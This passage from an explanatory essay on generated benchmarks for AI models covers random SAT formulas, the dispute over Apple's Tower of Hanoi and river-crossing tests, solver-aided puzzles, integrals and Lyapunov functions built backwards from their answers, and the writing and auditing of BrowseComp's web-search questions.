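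The level-10 formulas are also not hard in the sense of the previous section. They have one clause per variable, far below the ratio of about 4.27 at which random 3-SAT is hardest. A random assignment satisfies 80 random clauses with probability (7/8)⁸⁰, or about 1 in 44,000, so a laptop guessing at random would find a solution in a fraction of a second. A patient person could usually solve one on paper by finding a variable that appears only plain or only negated, setting it to satisfy its clauses, crossing those clauses out, and repeating.

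So NP-completeness doesn't explain the models' failures. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning contained calculation errors, loops and guesses, and it sometimes tried to reuse the solution to the example in the prompt. QwQ-32B, a smaller model, mostly returned answers in a format the verifier couldn't read, largely because its reasoning hit a 7,500-token limit.

### Whether the supply can run out

Yang and colleagues call their benchmark "ever-scaling". If models master level 10, someone can add level 11, and new instances stop models from memorising answers. They had not tested newer models such as o3 and GPT-5, but others have since tested later models on similar problems. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) compares twelve models on paired problems, one in P and one NP-complete. With a single attempt per problem, the models averaged 63.8% on the problems in P and 35.4% on the NP-complete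 ones. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94.4% and 68.4%, so it has little room left to improve on the problems in P but more on the NP-complete ones.

Developers can still train a model on a generator's puzzles, even if the test uses new instances. In *NP-ENGINE*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) wrote generators and verifiers for ten hard optimisation problems and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In line with Wei's prediction, about 5,000 training examples raised its rate of valid answers from 29.6% to 93.1%, slightly above the 91.5% of OpenAI's o3.

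Valid answers to some of these problems are easy to find. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, any route that visits every town once is valid. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the quality of each answer with that of a simple heuristic program, counting invalid answers as zero. The trained model averaged 47% and o3 averaged 77%. Training had taught the small model to follow the rules far better than to find good solutions, a difference that checking only validity would not have shown.

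A model can also get around the size setting by writing code. Yang and colleagues chose NP-complete problems partly because a model can write a fast program for any problem in P, but nobody has a fast program for every instance of an NP-complete problem. They conclude that tools would raise scores without exhausting the benchmark. This argument is again about the worst case. WalkSAT, the local-search solver from the previous section, could already solve random formulas with 10,000 variables two decades ago, so it could easily solve ones with 80.

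A builder could make the formula harder to solve by using thousands of variables near the threshold and choosing negations that don't reveal the planted solution. But 10,000 variables at 4.2 clauses per variable make 42,000 clauses, which is hundreds of thousands of tokens for a model to read. A model with a solver would also do little more than copy the formula into it, so the score would depend mainly on which solver the model had.

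Without code, the model has to carry out every step in text, so length itself becomes an obstacle. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, tested this with 2-SAT, in which each clause has only two literals. 2-SAT is in P because a program can follow implications from clause to clause. For example, "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true. The formula has no solution exactly when, for some variable, setting it to true forces it to be false and setting it to false forces it to be true.

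The team built formulas with such a contradiction, keeping the logic the same and changing only the number of clauses, and asked open-weight models whether a solution existed. Qwen3-Next was right about all the formulas with 5 clauses and 76.7% of those with 100. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, dropped from 91.7% to 40%.

The same study supports the earlier advice to ask for the solution itself. On one family of solvable formulas with ten clauses, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model always answered correctly that a solution existed, but it produced a working assignment only 1.7% of the time. It was never right on the five-clause formulas without a solution, so it was apparently answering "yes" regardless of the formula.

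### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, started the best-known argument about puzzle size. It tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, a river crossing, a checker-jumping puzzle, and blocks world, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. The models had to list every move without running code. A simulator replayed the list, and one illegal move meant failure.

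As the puzzles grew, accuracy fell to almost zero, which happened at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability beyond a certain complexity. The press covered the paper widely, and critics soon found a fault in it.

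The fault was in the river-crossing puzzle, in which a number of actors, each with an agent, must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. Shojaee and colleagues increased the number of pairs but kept the boat at three places. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that this puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) give the exact limits in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. A boat with two places can carry at most three pairs across, a boat with three places at most five, and a boat with four or more places any number.

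A short search program would have caught this. With six pairs, the 12 people and the boat can each be on either of two banks, which makes 2¹³ = 8,192 possible arrangements. A computer can check every arrangement that legal moves can reach and find that the goal isn't among them. Planting a solution would have caught it too, because the team would have needed a solution that their own simulator accepted before using the puzzle, and none exists for six pairs. As it was, the simulator would have rejected every possible answer, including a correct statement that the puzzle was impossible.

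In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited the river crossing to fewer than six pairs. They argue that their main finding still holds because the models already failed with three pairs and a boat for two. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule by about the fourth. Their reply is fair, but it also means that the impossible larger puzzles added nothing to the evidence.

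Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then gave solvable crossings to another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The large puzzle is easier because a simple routine solves it. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across after 197 crossings, with every actor always beside the right agent. No such routine exists when the boat holds three, and few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was supposed to control the difficulty, but it is a poor measure of it.

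Lawsen's other main objection was that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the moves for 12 disks but not 13. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. However, the models were already failing at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen suggested that the models stopped when they could have continued, and quoted one that cut its list short to avoid making it too long.

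Later evidence counts against this explanation for the smaller puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal move usually came around move 40 or 50 out of 255, long before length could matter. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a test with a budget of 30,000 tokens in which no model's answer was cut off, and concludes that token limits weren't the main cause. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but it still began to fail at around eight disks.

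(According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said that the comment, which Claude Opus partly wrote, was a joke filled with errors. The objection about the river crossing holds regardless, since anyone can confirm it with a search.)

Small slips could explain some of the collapse, so a sudden drop in the score doesn't have to mean a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each token right with probability p and never corrects itself, it gets all T tokens right with probability pᵀ. For 10,000 tokens, this is about 37% when p is 0.9999 and less than 0.005% when p is 0.999.

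But a constant error rate per move doesn't fit the results. If a model makes its first mistake around move 45, it makes about one mistake every 45 moves. At that rate it would complete the 31 moves for five disks only half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks. Its error rate per move must have risen with the number of disks. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) combines length with two other influences on errors: how local the effect of each move is, and how many moves are available.

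When Shojaee and colleagues put the recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models' scores hardly changed, which suggests that the models failed at carrying out the steps, not at finding the method. Lawsen asked several models of the same generation for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. P3 had already offered the choice between writing out a solution and writing a program that produces it in 2021.

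Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on code by comparing their test to an exam in which students integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the students understand the method. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter. The exam comparison is less convincing because students don't have to write out 255 nearly identical lines. A list of moves tests whether a model can execute a method without error, which is worth knowing, but a single score for the whole list can't separate that from the ability to find the method.

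### Puzzles with a solver at hand

*ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) tests models that may use code. It has 64 puzzles written in plain language, each in an easy and a hard version. The model must translate each one into rules for clingo, a program that searches for solutions to a set of logical constraints. The program finds the answer, and a separate script checks it against the original puzzle.

For many of the hard versions, Szeider chose a solution first and built the puzzle around it, which proved more reliable than writing constraints and hoping they could all be satisfied at once. The checking script accepts any valid solution, and for optimisation problems it compares the result with the known optimum. An earlier, similar collection compared the model's program with a stored one, character by character. Its builders reported that this rejected three out of four correct programs that differed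 from the stored version only in form.

An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all 128 puzzles in every run. It could run code, read the solver's error messages and try again. It ran code about eight times on average on the hard puzzles, and 26 times on a puzzle about assembling DNA sequences. The collection includes versions of the Tower of Hanoi and blocks world, two of the puzzles from the Apple paper.

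The perfect score is impressive evidence that the model can translate puzzles into rules. It is weaker evidence that the model can search, because clingo did the searching, and Szeider had kept the puzzles small enough for it to finish within 20 seconds. Larger puzzles would test clingo more than the model. To make this collection harder for an agent, a builder would need puzzles that are harder to translate into rules, and no size setting directly controls that difficulty. Szeider counted how many of seven kinds of reasoning each hard puzzle involved and found no significant link between that count and the number of code runs the puzzle took.

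A tool that only keeps records helps less than one that searches. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026), two models played a deduction game with and without a table of the remaining possibilities. The table reduced wrong deductions overall and made final accusations more accurate, but one of the models, GPT-4o-mini, made wrong deductions at about the same rate with or without it. The table keeps track of what a model has ruled out, but the model still has to make each deduction itself.

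### Certifying a puzzle before anyone sees it

The impossible river crossings got into a test because nobody checked them first. Eisner (2026), in *EnigmaForge*, makes such checks part of the generator. Each puzzle is a bundle of invented documents, such as letters, receipts and logbook notes, that together determine a set of hidden facts. The generator works as follows:

1. It picks a hidden world at random, by giving a value to each of 8 to 42 variables. One variable might be whose mark a crate carries.
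2. It derives constraints that hold in that world, and adds more until no other world fits.
3. It drops constraints that it can do without, starting with those that state a value outright.
4. It adds a rule that forbids the hidden world and asks a SAT solver for a solution. If there is none, the hidden world is the only one that fits.
5. It removes each clue in turn and asks the solver again. This time a second solution must appear, or the clue was unnecessary.

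A second program checks the solver's result by brute force, and the generator discards any puzzle for which the two results differ. Every puzzle has a solution because the generator starts from one. In one small example, two of the clues are that the broker's stamp and the chandlery invoice show the same number, and that the invoice shows 3, so the stamp must also show 3. The second clue is needed because without it both could show 1, 2 or 4 instead.

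Proving that a puzzle has only one solution ensures that marking against an answer key won't reject a different correct answer. Eisner also tests the marking with two programs. One receives the constraints directly and must score 100%, which guards against false rejects. The other copies the story back and must score zero, which guards against false accepts. The first test would have exposed the Apple paper's error, since no program could have scored 100% on the river crossings.

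Eisner ran 25 models on 600 puzzles. Some versions stated the question, while others gave only the documents, so the model had to detect that they contained a puzzle and work out what to do. A model succeeded only if it recovered every fact and took the action the documents' rules required. GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall, at 80.3%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 74.2%. On the versions without a question, scores ranged from 3.6% to 80.1%. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash scored 37 percentage points lower on these than on the versions with a question, while GPT-6 Sol scored 14 points higher.

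The logic adds little difficulty. A program that starts from the constraints and repeatedly draws the obvious conclusions gets 0.998 on the fact score, which runs from 0 to 1, so a solver would help little if a model had misread the documents. Copying out the facts that the documents state directly already earns 0.737. Most models did worse as the size setting made the worlds larger, but the level-by-level figures are hard to trust because Eisner gives GPT-6 Sol 75% overall on the puzzles without a question, yet between 95% and 98% at each of the six levels.

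Some scores are too low for reasons unrelated to ability. Content filters blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of the 600 puzzles, so its overall score was 1.7%. It recovered nearly all the facts on the 14 puzzles it answered. Eisner marks such results as lower bounds.

A more serious weakness is that the proofs apply to the constraints and not to the English. One clue in the published example reads, "Nothing in the record states the consignment tag carried Juno's mark", followed by a remark that the absence is itself the record. The generator uses this wording to say that the tag does carry Juno's mark, as it does in the certified solution. A careful reader would more likely conclude that the record doesn't settle whose mark the tag carries. That reader gets no constraint from the clue, and the generator's certificate shows that without it the puzzle has more than one solution, although the answer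 key accepts only one.

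## Running an easy operation backwards: integrals and stability functions

Students can learn to differentiate in a few weeks, because a short list of rules covers nearly every formula they will meet. Integration reverses differentiation, but no short list of rules covers it, and even commercial software sometimes fails at it. A test builder can exploit this by writing down an answer, differentiating it, and asking for the integral of the result. A problem that gives the output of an easy operation and asks for the input is called an inverse problem.

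### An integral made from its answer

Suppose the builder picks x ln(x² + 1) as the answer. The product rule gives its derivative:

ln(x² + 1) + 2x²/(x² + 1).

The builder prints this derivative and asks for its integral. A solver who integrates the two terms separately gets x ln(x² + 1) − 2x + 2 arctan x from the first and 2x − 2 arctan x from the second. When the solver adds them, everything except the chosen answer cancels. The builder did none of this work and knows that the problem has an answer in ordinary notation. A formula picked at random often has no such integral. For example, no combination of the usual functions has e^(x²) as its derivative.

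To mark a reply, a program differentiates it and compares the result with the problem. The program therefore also accepts x ln(x² + 1) + 7, which is correct, and correct answers written in another form. *LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark for language models, makes integration problems by differentiating random functions. One of its stored answers contains −sin(7) sin(8x) − cos(7) cos(8x), which most people would write as −cos(7 − 8x). Its checker accepts either form because it tests whether two expressions are equivalent.

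The comparison is the weak step. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, notes that no program can decide in every case whether two such formulas are equal, although the problem is usually manageable in practice. Checkers therefore try several methods. The checker in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) first compares the form of the two expressions, then compares their values at random points, and finally attempts a symbolic proof under a time limit.

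A general procedure for integration, the Risch algorithm, exists, so differentiation is not a one-way function in the cryptographic sense. But the algorithm's full description takes more than 100 pages, and *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019) points out that no current software implements all of it.

### Three generators and what they produce

Lample and Charton needed millions of solved integrals to train a small neural network, and made them in three ways.

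Forward generation writes a random function and tries to integrate it with SymPy, a free algebra program. If SymPy fails, the generator discards the function. SymPy often fails on long functions and those with denominators, according to *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023).

Backward generation, the method above, is fast and never fails, but it rarely produces simple problems with long answers. The integral of x³ sin x takes 15 operators to write, so a random generator is very unlikely to produce it.

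The third generator fills part of that gap with integration by parts. If F and G are functions with derivatives f and g, then

∫Fg = FG − ∫fG,

so each known integral can yield a new one. With F = x and G = −cos x, the known integral of −cos x gives the integral of x sin x, which is sin x − x cos x.

The table compares the three kinds of problem and shows how well models trained on different kinds solved them. Lengths are in symbols, and each model got 50 guesses per problem.

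| How the test problems were made | Average length of problem | Average length of answer | Trained on forward problems | Trained on backward problems | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 19 | 50 | 96.2% | 27.5% | 94.3% |
| Backward | 70 | 21 | 17.2% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| By parts | 18 | 26 | 88.9% | 59.2% | 99.7% |

Differentiating a formula usually makes it longer, so backward problems tend to be longer than their answers. A model trained only on them learns that integrating shortens a formula, and then fails on x⁵ sin x, whose integral is much longer. A builder who tested that model only on backward problems would report 99.7% accuracy and miss this failure.

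SymPy's scores also depend heavily on the generator. It solves every forward problem, because the generator kept only problems SymPy could solve, but Lample and Charton found that it solves 30% of the backward ones. Neither figure measures how well SymPy handles the integrals people bring to it.

### How generated integrals differ from those people meet

Lample and Charton's network solved 98.4% of 500 backward problems with a single guess at each. Mathematica, a leading commercial program, solved 84% with 30 seconds for each. Lample and Charton concluded that their method outperformed such programs. Davis objected that it did so only on very long expressions that happen to have much shorter integrals, and knew of no practical application that produces many of these.

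Davis also suspected that the way the problems were written could reveal their answers. Differentiating a function nested inside others gives a product with one factor for each layer, and a program will probably always print the factors in the same order. A model could learn to read the answer from that order, much as a majority vote recovers a naively planted assignment. Nobody had tested the network with the factors rearranged. The test also left out functions with no elementary integral, because backward generation can't make them. Given such a function, Mathematica stops without an answer or runs out of time, whereas the network always produces an answer, which must be wrong.

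The generator also misses some ordinary-looking integrals. Differentiating a fraction usually squares its denominator, so 1/ln x gives −1/(x (ln x)²). To get the simpler 1/(x ln x), the generator has to start from a function containing ln(ln x), which it rarely produces. *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) describes this gap and proposes a generator that fills it.

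*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) tested Lample and Charton's best network on short integrals of the kind users often type in. These are far easier for a person than the problems the network solved almost every time. The network gave the integral of 17 cos(83x) as sin(83x)/17, when the answer is 17 sin(83x)/83. On 1,000 problems of this form, with coefficients in the training range, its first choice was wrong 28% of the time. It could integrate x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately but not their sum.

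The best measurement of the mismatch is in *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (Barket, England and Gerhard, 2025). Maple, another commercial program, has 13 methods of integration, and the paper's model predicts which will give the simplest answer. It was right almost 90% of the time on new problems from the six generators used to train it, but 73% of the time on 13,040 problems that Maple's makers had collected from user queries, bug reports and their own tests. The model only chooses a method, and bug reports may contain more awkward cases than everyday use does. Even so, the drop of about 17 points suggests that using a variety of generators is not enough to reproduce the problems people meet. The paper also warns that generators can produce integrals that differ only in their coefficients, so a new test problem may have a near-copy in the training data.

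For some problems, no generator can produce every instance. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves this for fast programs that produce NP-hard yes-or-no questions along with their answers. When such a program produces a question whose answer is "no", its coin tosses are a certificate of that answer, because anyone can rerun the program with the same tosses. If it could produce every "no" question, all of them would have short certificates, which most theorists believe is impossible. So the program leaves some questions out, and the ones it produces form an easier problem.

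Problems in this easier class may still be hard, since the yes-or-no version of factoring belongs to it. The theorem also doesn't apply when a builder asks only for solutions to solvable problems. Naive planting, for instance, can produce every 3-SAT formula that has a solution, though not with equal probability.

Instead of using generators, builders can collect integrals that people wrote. *AntiderivBench* (Piotrowski and Yang) uses problems from the Integration Bee, an annual contest at MIT, and adds harder versions made by symbolic manipulation. *Generate, Verify, Refine* (Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues, 2026) gathers about 1,500 hard integrals from books and existing benchmarks, and reports that leading models do well on them unaided. Such problems are closer to what people find interesting, but many have been in print for years, so there is a greater risk that models saw them in training.

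Backward generation also has no dial for difficulty. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, let one model write integrals with their answers and measure how often another model fails on them. In one example, the first model starts from −1/x and arrives at this integrand:

(sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|))/x².

Its integral is −sin(ln|x|)/x. SymPy differentiates each proposed answer, and the pair counts only if the result matches the original function. Without that check, the model could get the maximum difficulty score by attaching wrong answers to its problems, since no correct solution would match them.

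### Building a system around a Lyapunov function

With integrals, the builder at least has software that often works in the hard direction. For the next problem, no general method is known.

A dynamical system is a set of equations that describe how quantities change over time, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. A state of rest is stable if the system stays close to it whenever it starts close enough. Finding a Lyapunov function is enough to prove stability. This function gives every state a number that is zero at rest, positive everywhere else, and grows without limit as the state gets farther from rest. The number never increases as the system moves. For a pendulum with friction, energy behaves this way near the resting position.

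A Lyapunov function is therefore a certificate of stability. Mathematicians have looked for a general way to find one since 1892. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, choose the function first and then construct a system that has it as a Lyapunov function.

Take V = x² + y², the squared distance from the resting point. V rises most steeply in the direction (2x, 2y), its gradient. The simplest stable system moves straight downhill, with x changing at the rate −2x and y at −2y. But then a solver can recover V by integrating the equations, so the problem is no harder than the ones above. Alfarano and colleagues disguise it with two changes:

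1. They multiply each downhill rate by a random function that is never negative. Multiplying the second by x² gives (−2x, −2x²y), which still never goes uphill.
2. They add a random sideways movement, at right angles to the gradient, which leaves V unchanged. One such movement is (−3xy, 3x²).

Adding these together gives x′ = −2x − 3xy and y′ = 3x² − 2x²y. The stability function x² + y² is not obvious from these equations.

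The textbook way to compute the sideways movements scales each to length one, which leaves the length of the gradient visible in the equations. A model could use that length to work back to V, so the team chose movements without this scaling. They compare using the scaled movements to asking for the roots of a polynomial already written as (X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7).

To check a proposed V, a program calculates how fast V changes as the system moves. In the example, the rate is −4x² − 4x²y², which is minus the sum of (2x)² and (2xy)², so it is never positive. For polynomial systems, the team's checker searches for sums of squares like this one. For other systems, the team uses numerical search and a solver that works with intervals of values, which guarantees the result only within a chosen distance of the resting point. An answer key would not work because a system can have infinitely many Lyapunov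 functions. For example, any positive multiple of a correct answer is also correct.

This check is much slower than multiplying two primes. On functions known to be correct, the sum-of-squares checker timed out in 10.4% of cases with a ten-minute limit and 4.7% with a one-hour limit. Alfarano and colleagues count a timeout as a wrong answer, so their scores may be too low. For integrals, Welleck and colleagues counted timeouts as correct. Test designers should state which rule they use, because the first rejects some correct answers and the second accepts some wrong ones.

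### Scores on built and newly drawn systems

Alfarano and colleagues trained a model on a million backward-built polynomial systems and tested it on several kinds of system. They made the forward-built systems by drawing equations at random and keeping those that an existing solver could solve. In one forward-built set, the task is to find barrier functions, a weaker version of Lyapunov functions that may equal zero away from the resting point. The newly drawn systems are also random, but no solver was used to select them. The second column of scores is for a model whose training data also included 300 barrier examples.

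| Systems in the test | Backward training only | With 300 barrier examples |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-built | 100% | 99% |
| Forward-built, Lyapunov functions | 73% | 83% |
| Forward-built, barrier functions | 35% | 89% |
| Newly drawn, 2 or 3 equations | – | 11.8% |
| Newly drawn, 2 to 5 equations | – | 10.1% |

The score of 73% is good evidence that the model had not merely learned to undo the generator, since these systems did not come from it. The scores on newly drawn systems are harder to interpret. The team removed systems that a standard test shows to be unstable, but nobody knows how many of the rest are stable, so a score of 10% could mean that the model found nearly all the Lyapunov functions that exist or only a small share of them. The scores can still be compared with those of other solvers, the best of which reached 2.1% on the larger systems.

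A 0.03% change in the training data raised the score from 35% to 89%, and 30 examples were enough to reach 61%. So few examples can hardly have taught the model much mathematics. They more likely showed it what kind of answer to give, especially since 10,000 extra examples with Lyapunov functions raised the barrier score only to 38%. If so, most of the original failures came from unfamiliarity with the kind of answer required, and a test builder who had stopped at 35% would have badly underestimated the model.

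The team also gave 75 forward-built problems to 25 master's students taking a course on the subject. The students solved 9.3%, compared with 84% for the model, but they had only ten minutes per problem.

In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) use a language model to suggest the terms of a Lyapunov function and a separate program to fit the coefficients. They compare the method's results on 109 systems that engineers and mathematicians chose to publish in the control literature with its results on 600 systems generated with Alfarano and colleagues' procedure. ANLC, in the last row, is an earlier tool that represents the function as a neural network.

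| Solver | 109 published systems | 600 generated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model, no special training | 72% | 21% |
| The same model, trained on generated systems | 78% | 50% |
| Alfarano and colleagues' type of model | 38% | 24% |
| ANLC | 58% | 13% |

Training more than doubled the language model's score on generated systems but added only six points on published ones, partly because it had less room to improve there. Training eliminated 36% of the model's failures on generated systems and 23% on published ones. The model's earlier training data may also have included some of the published solutions, although the method often found functions that differed from the published ones.

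The last two rows matter more to a test builder, because the ranking reverses. Alfarano and colleagues' type of model beats ANLC on generated systems but loses to it on published ones. This is partly because ANLC looks for functions that work within a limited region, which is all the published examples require, while the other model was trained to find functions that work everywhere. Still, anyone who chose between the two tools using only the generated test would pick the worse one for the published problems.

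### Turning other problems round

School mathematics problems can be inverted too. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes an existing problem, hides one of its numbers, states the original answer, and asks for the hidden number. For example, "How many pencils are in 12 boxes of 8?" becomes "How many boxes of 8 make 96 pencils?"

The reversed question here is about as easy as the original, as is often the case. Reversing questions from the 2024 AIME, an American school contest, lowered DeepSeek-R1-32B's score from 56.8% to 37.5%, while reversing those from the 2025 contest raised Gemma3-27B's from 16.4% to 43.6%. Zhao and colleagues partly attribute such rises to low starting scores and small numbers of problems. Another possible reason is that the numbers in a question tend to be small and round, which makes them easier to guess than its answer.

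Reversing an operation can also produce a problem with more than one answer. For example, 9, 16 and 23 all leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Zhao and colleagues therefore have a language model solve each new problem, and they keep it only if the model finds the hidden number. This removes many faulty questions, but it also limits the test to questions the checking model can solve. Integrals don't have this limit, because differentiation can check their answers.

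Running a program is also easier than working out what it does. In the tasks from *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026), a solver sees inputs and outputs of a hidden program, such as one that adds numbers in an unfamiliar base, and has to reconstruct the program. A different program can match every example shown, but the builder has the original and can compare the two on as many new inputs as needed. Some software tests are built in a similar way, by planting a defect in working code.

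An inverse problem can look difficult even when a routine procedure solves it. In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026), models have to recover the original input from a compression program's output, and they do worse as inputs get longer. Existing decompression programs do this in moments, but a model without one has to carry out a known procedure step by step, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

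## Writing the question backwards from the answer: BrowseComp

An inverse problem can also start from a fact. BrowseComp, one of the examples in Wei's essay, is a set of 1,266 questions for AI systems that search the web. OpenAI released it in April 2025, with Wei as first author. Each question is inverted, meaning the writer chose the answer first and then described it through clues.

*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how the questions were written. A writer picked a person, place or thing and listed properties that together should fit nothing else. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an immigrant from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father had worked in law enforcement for over thirty years. The writers kept a question only if another person couldn't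 answer it within ten minutes. ChatGPT, with and without browsing, also had to fail, as did an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long web searches.

### Why the search is long and the check is short

As a rough illustration of how the clues work, suppose the 1990s produced 1,000 short-lived series with six main actors each. About 2% of Americans lived in Tennessee, so if actors are typical, about 11% of casts include somebody born there. The other two rates in the table are guesses.

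| Clue | Share of actors who fit | Series that fit this clue | Series that fit this clue and all those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived series of the 1990s | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actor born in Tennessee | 1 in 50 | 114 | 114 |
| Actor from the Caribbean | 1 in 100 | 59 | 7 |
| Father in law enforcement for over 30 years | 1 in 200 | 30 | 0.2 |

A searcher with no shortcut might have to read 6,000 biographies, but checking a proposed series only requires opening its cast list and three biographies. This is because people mostly organise web pages by name. A page about a series leads to its actors, and an actor's biography may mention the father's job, but nobody keeps a list of actors by their fathers' jobs. A clue is much weaker if such a list exists for it. For example, a database of birthplaces would cut the 1,000 series to 114 straight away.

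People find these questions hard even with plenty of time. Annotators for *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a later test described below, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried. They used only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

Most of the first AI systems tested scored below 10%. The best, which used specialised methods and a lot of computation on each question, reached about 50%. Allabadi and colleagues tested an open-source agent and products from Anthropic and Google on a sample of 60 questions, and all three scored zero. Their improved version of the open-source agent solved 10%.

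### When a second answer fits

The 0.2 in the last row of the table is the number of series we would expect to fit every clue by chance, besides the one the writer had in mind. On these numbers, there is about an 18% chance that the question has a second correct answer. The writer knows that the chosen series fits, but to confirm that no other series does, they would have to carry out the same long search that makes the question hard. A solver checked for second answers in *EnigmaForge*, but it can't do so here because nobody can list everything on the web.

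*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a Korean successor, gives a clear example of the problem. The solver must find a song that is the fourth track on a 2025 album, has a five-character title, and uses the Korean word for "it's okay" seven times in its lyrics. Anyone with the lyrics can check a proposed song in a minute, but to show that no other song fits, they would have to check the fourth track of every album released that year.

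If a question has a second correct answer, the grader wrongly rejects it because it doesn't match the answer key. The grader is usually a language model, to allow for differences in spelling or format. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) instruct the model not to solve the problem itself or argue for any other answer.

The writers kept a question only if existing models failed on it, and a model that gives a correct answer other than the reference answer counts as failing. This filter probably makes questions with several correct answers more common, because they are more likely to pass it than equally hard questions with only one.

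*BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese counterpart, shows how common the problem can be. Its team ran several AI agents on 404 difficult questions, and annotators checked whether any answer that differed from the key also met every condition. They found such answers for 115 questions (28%), which the team dropped, leaving 289.

Two audits have examined the original BrowseComp questions. In one, Chen and colleagues wanted to give every solver the same fixed collection of documents, so they needed pages that supported each answer. They gave OpenAI's o3 model the questions and answers and asked it for evidence, which 14 students then spent over 400 hours checking. Of the 1,005 questions that reached the students, 830 passed. Most of the others failed because the students couldn't find enough evidence in a reasonable time, which doesn't show that the answers were wrong. But the team also removed 13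 questions with ambiguous or multiple answers, including one that asked for the username of a story's author when the story credited three usernames. They also found questions that were mistaken, such as one about an author who later returned to acting, which confused two people with the same name.

The students started from the stored answer and checked that it fitted, so they were unlikely to come across other correct answers. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for them directly, using a system that splits a question into separate requirements and searches for evidence that each candidate answer meets each one. An audit of 200 of the 830 questions that had passed the earlier check found 10 more with errors. One asked for a player's former team, and three teams were correct. In another, the writer had again confused two people with the same name. The true error rate could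 be higher than 5%, because the audit could catch only errors that the system's searches exposed.

Wrong answers can look convincing if nobody checks every clue. In a small sample, wrong answers from GPT-5-mini met 43% of the requirements and those from Gemini 3 Flash met 81%, according to the system's own checks.

*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter procedure. One AI agent searches for rival answers, another checks the evidence about them, and a person reviews the findings. A question fails if the evidence doesn't rule out every plausible rival. The final set has 80 BrowseComp questions, and the team had changed 43 of them, often by adding a condition. That isn't an error rate, because some of the changes only adapted the question to a new document collection.

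Writers can also reduce the problem by adding a clue that helps with checking but not with searching. Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026), in *HyperBrowseComp*, call such clues fingerprints and give the example of a book that contains exactly 13 illustrations of cats. No search engine can find the book from this clue, but anyone who has the book can count the illustrations. If one series in a hundred matched a similar detail, adding it to the television question would cut the expected number of rivals from 0.2 to 0.002.

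### Scores near the ceiling

In February 2026, ten months after BrowseComp appeared, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.73% working alone and 86.57% as a team of agents, in which one divides up the work and the others search, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Lee and colleagues cite 84.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 83.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 85% on the 80 questions that Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had checked and revised. It searched a fixed collection of 553 million documents instead of the live web, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

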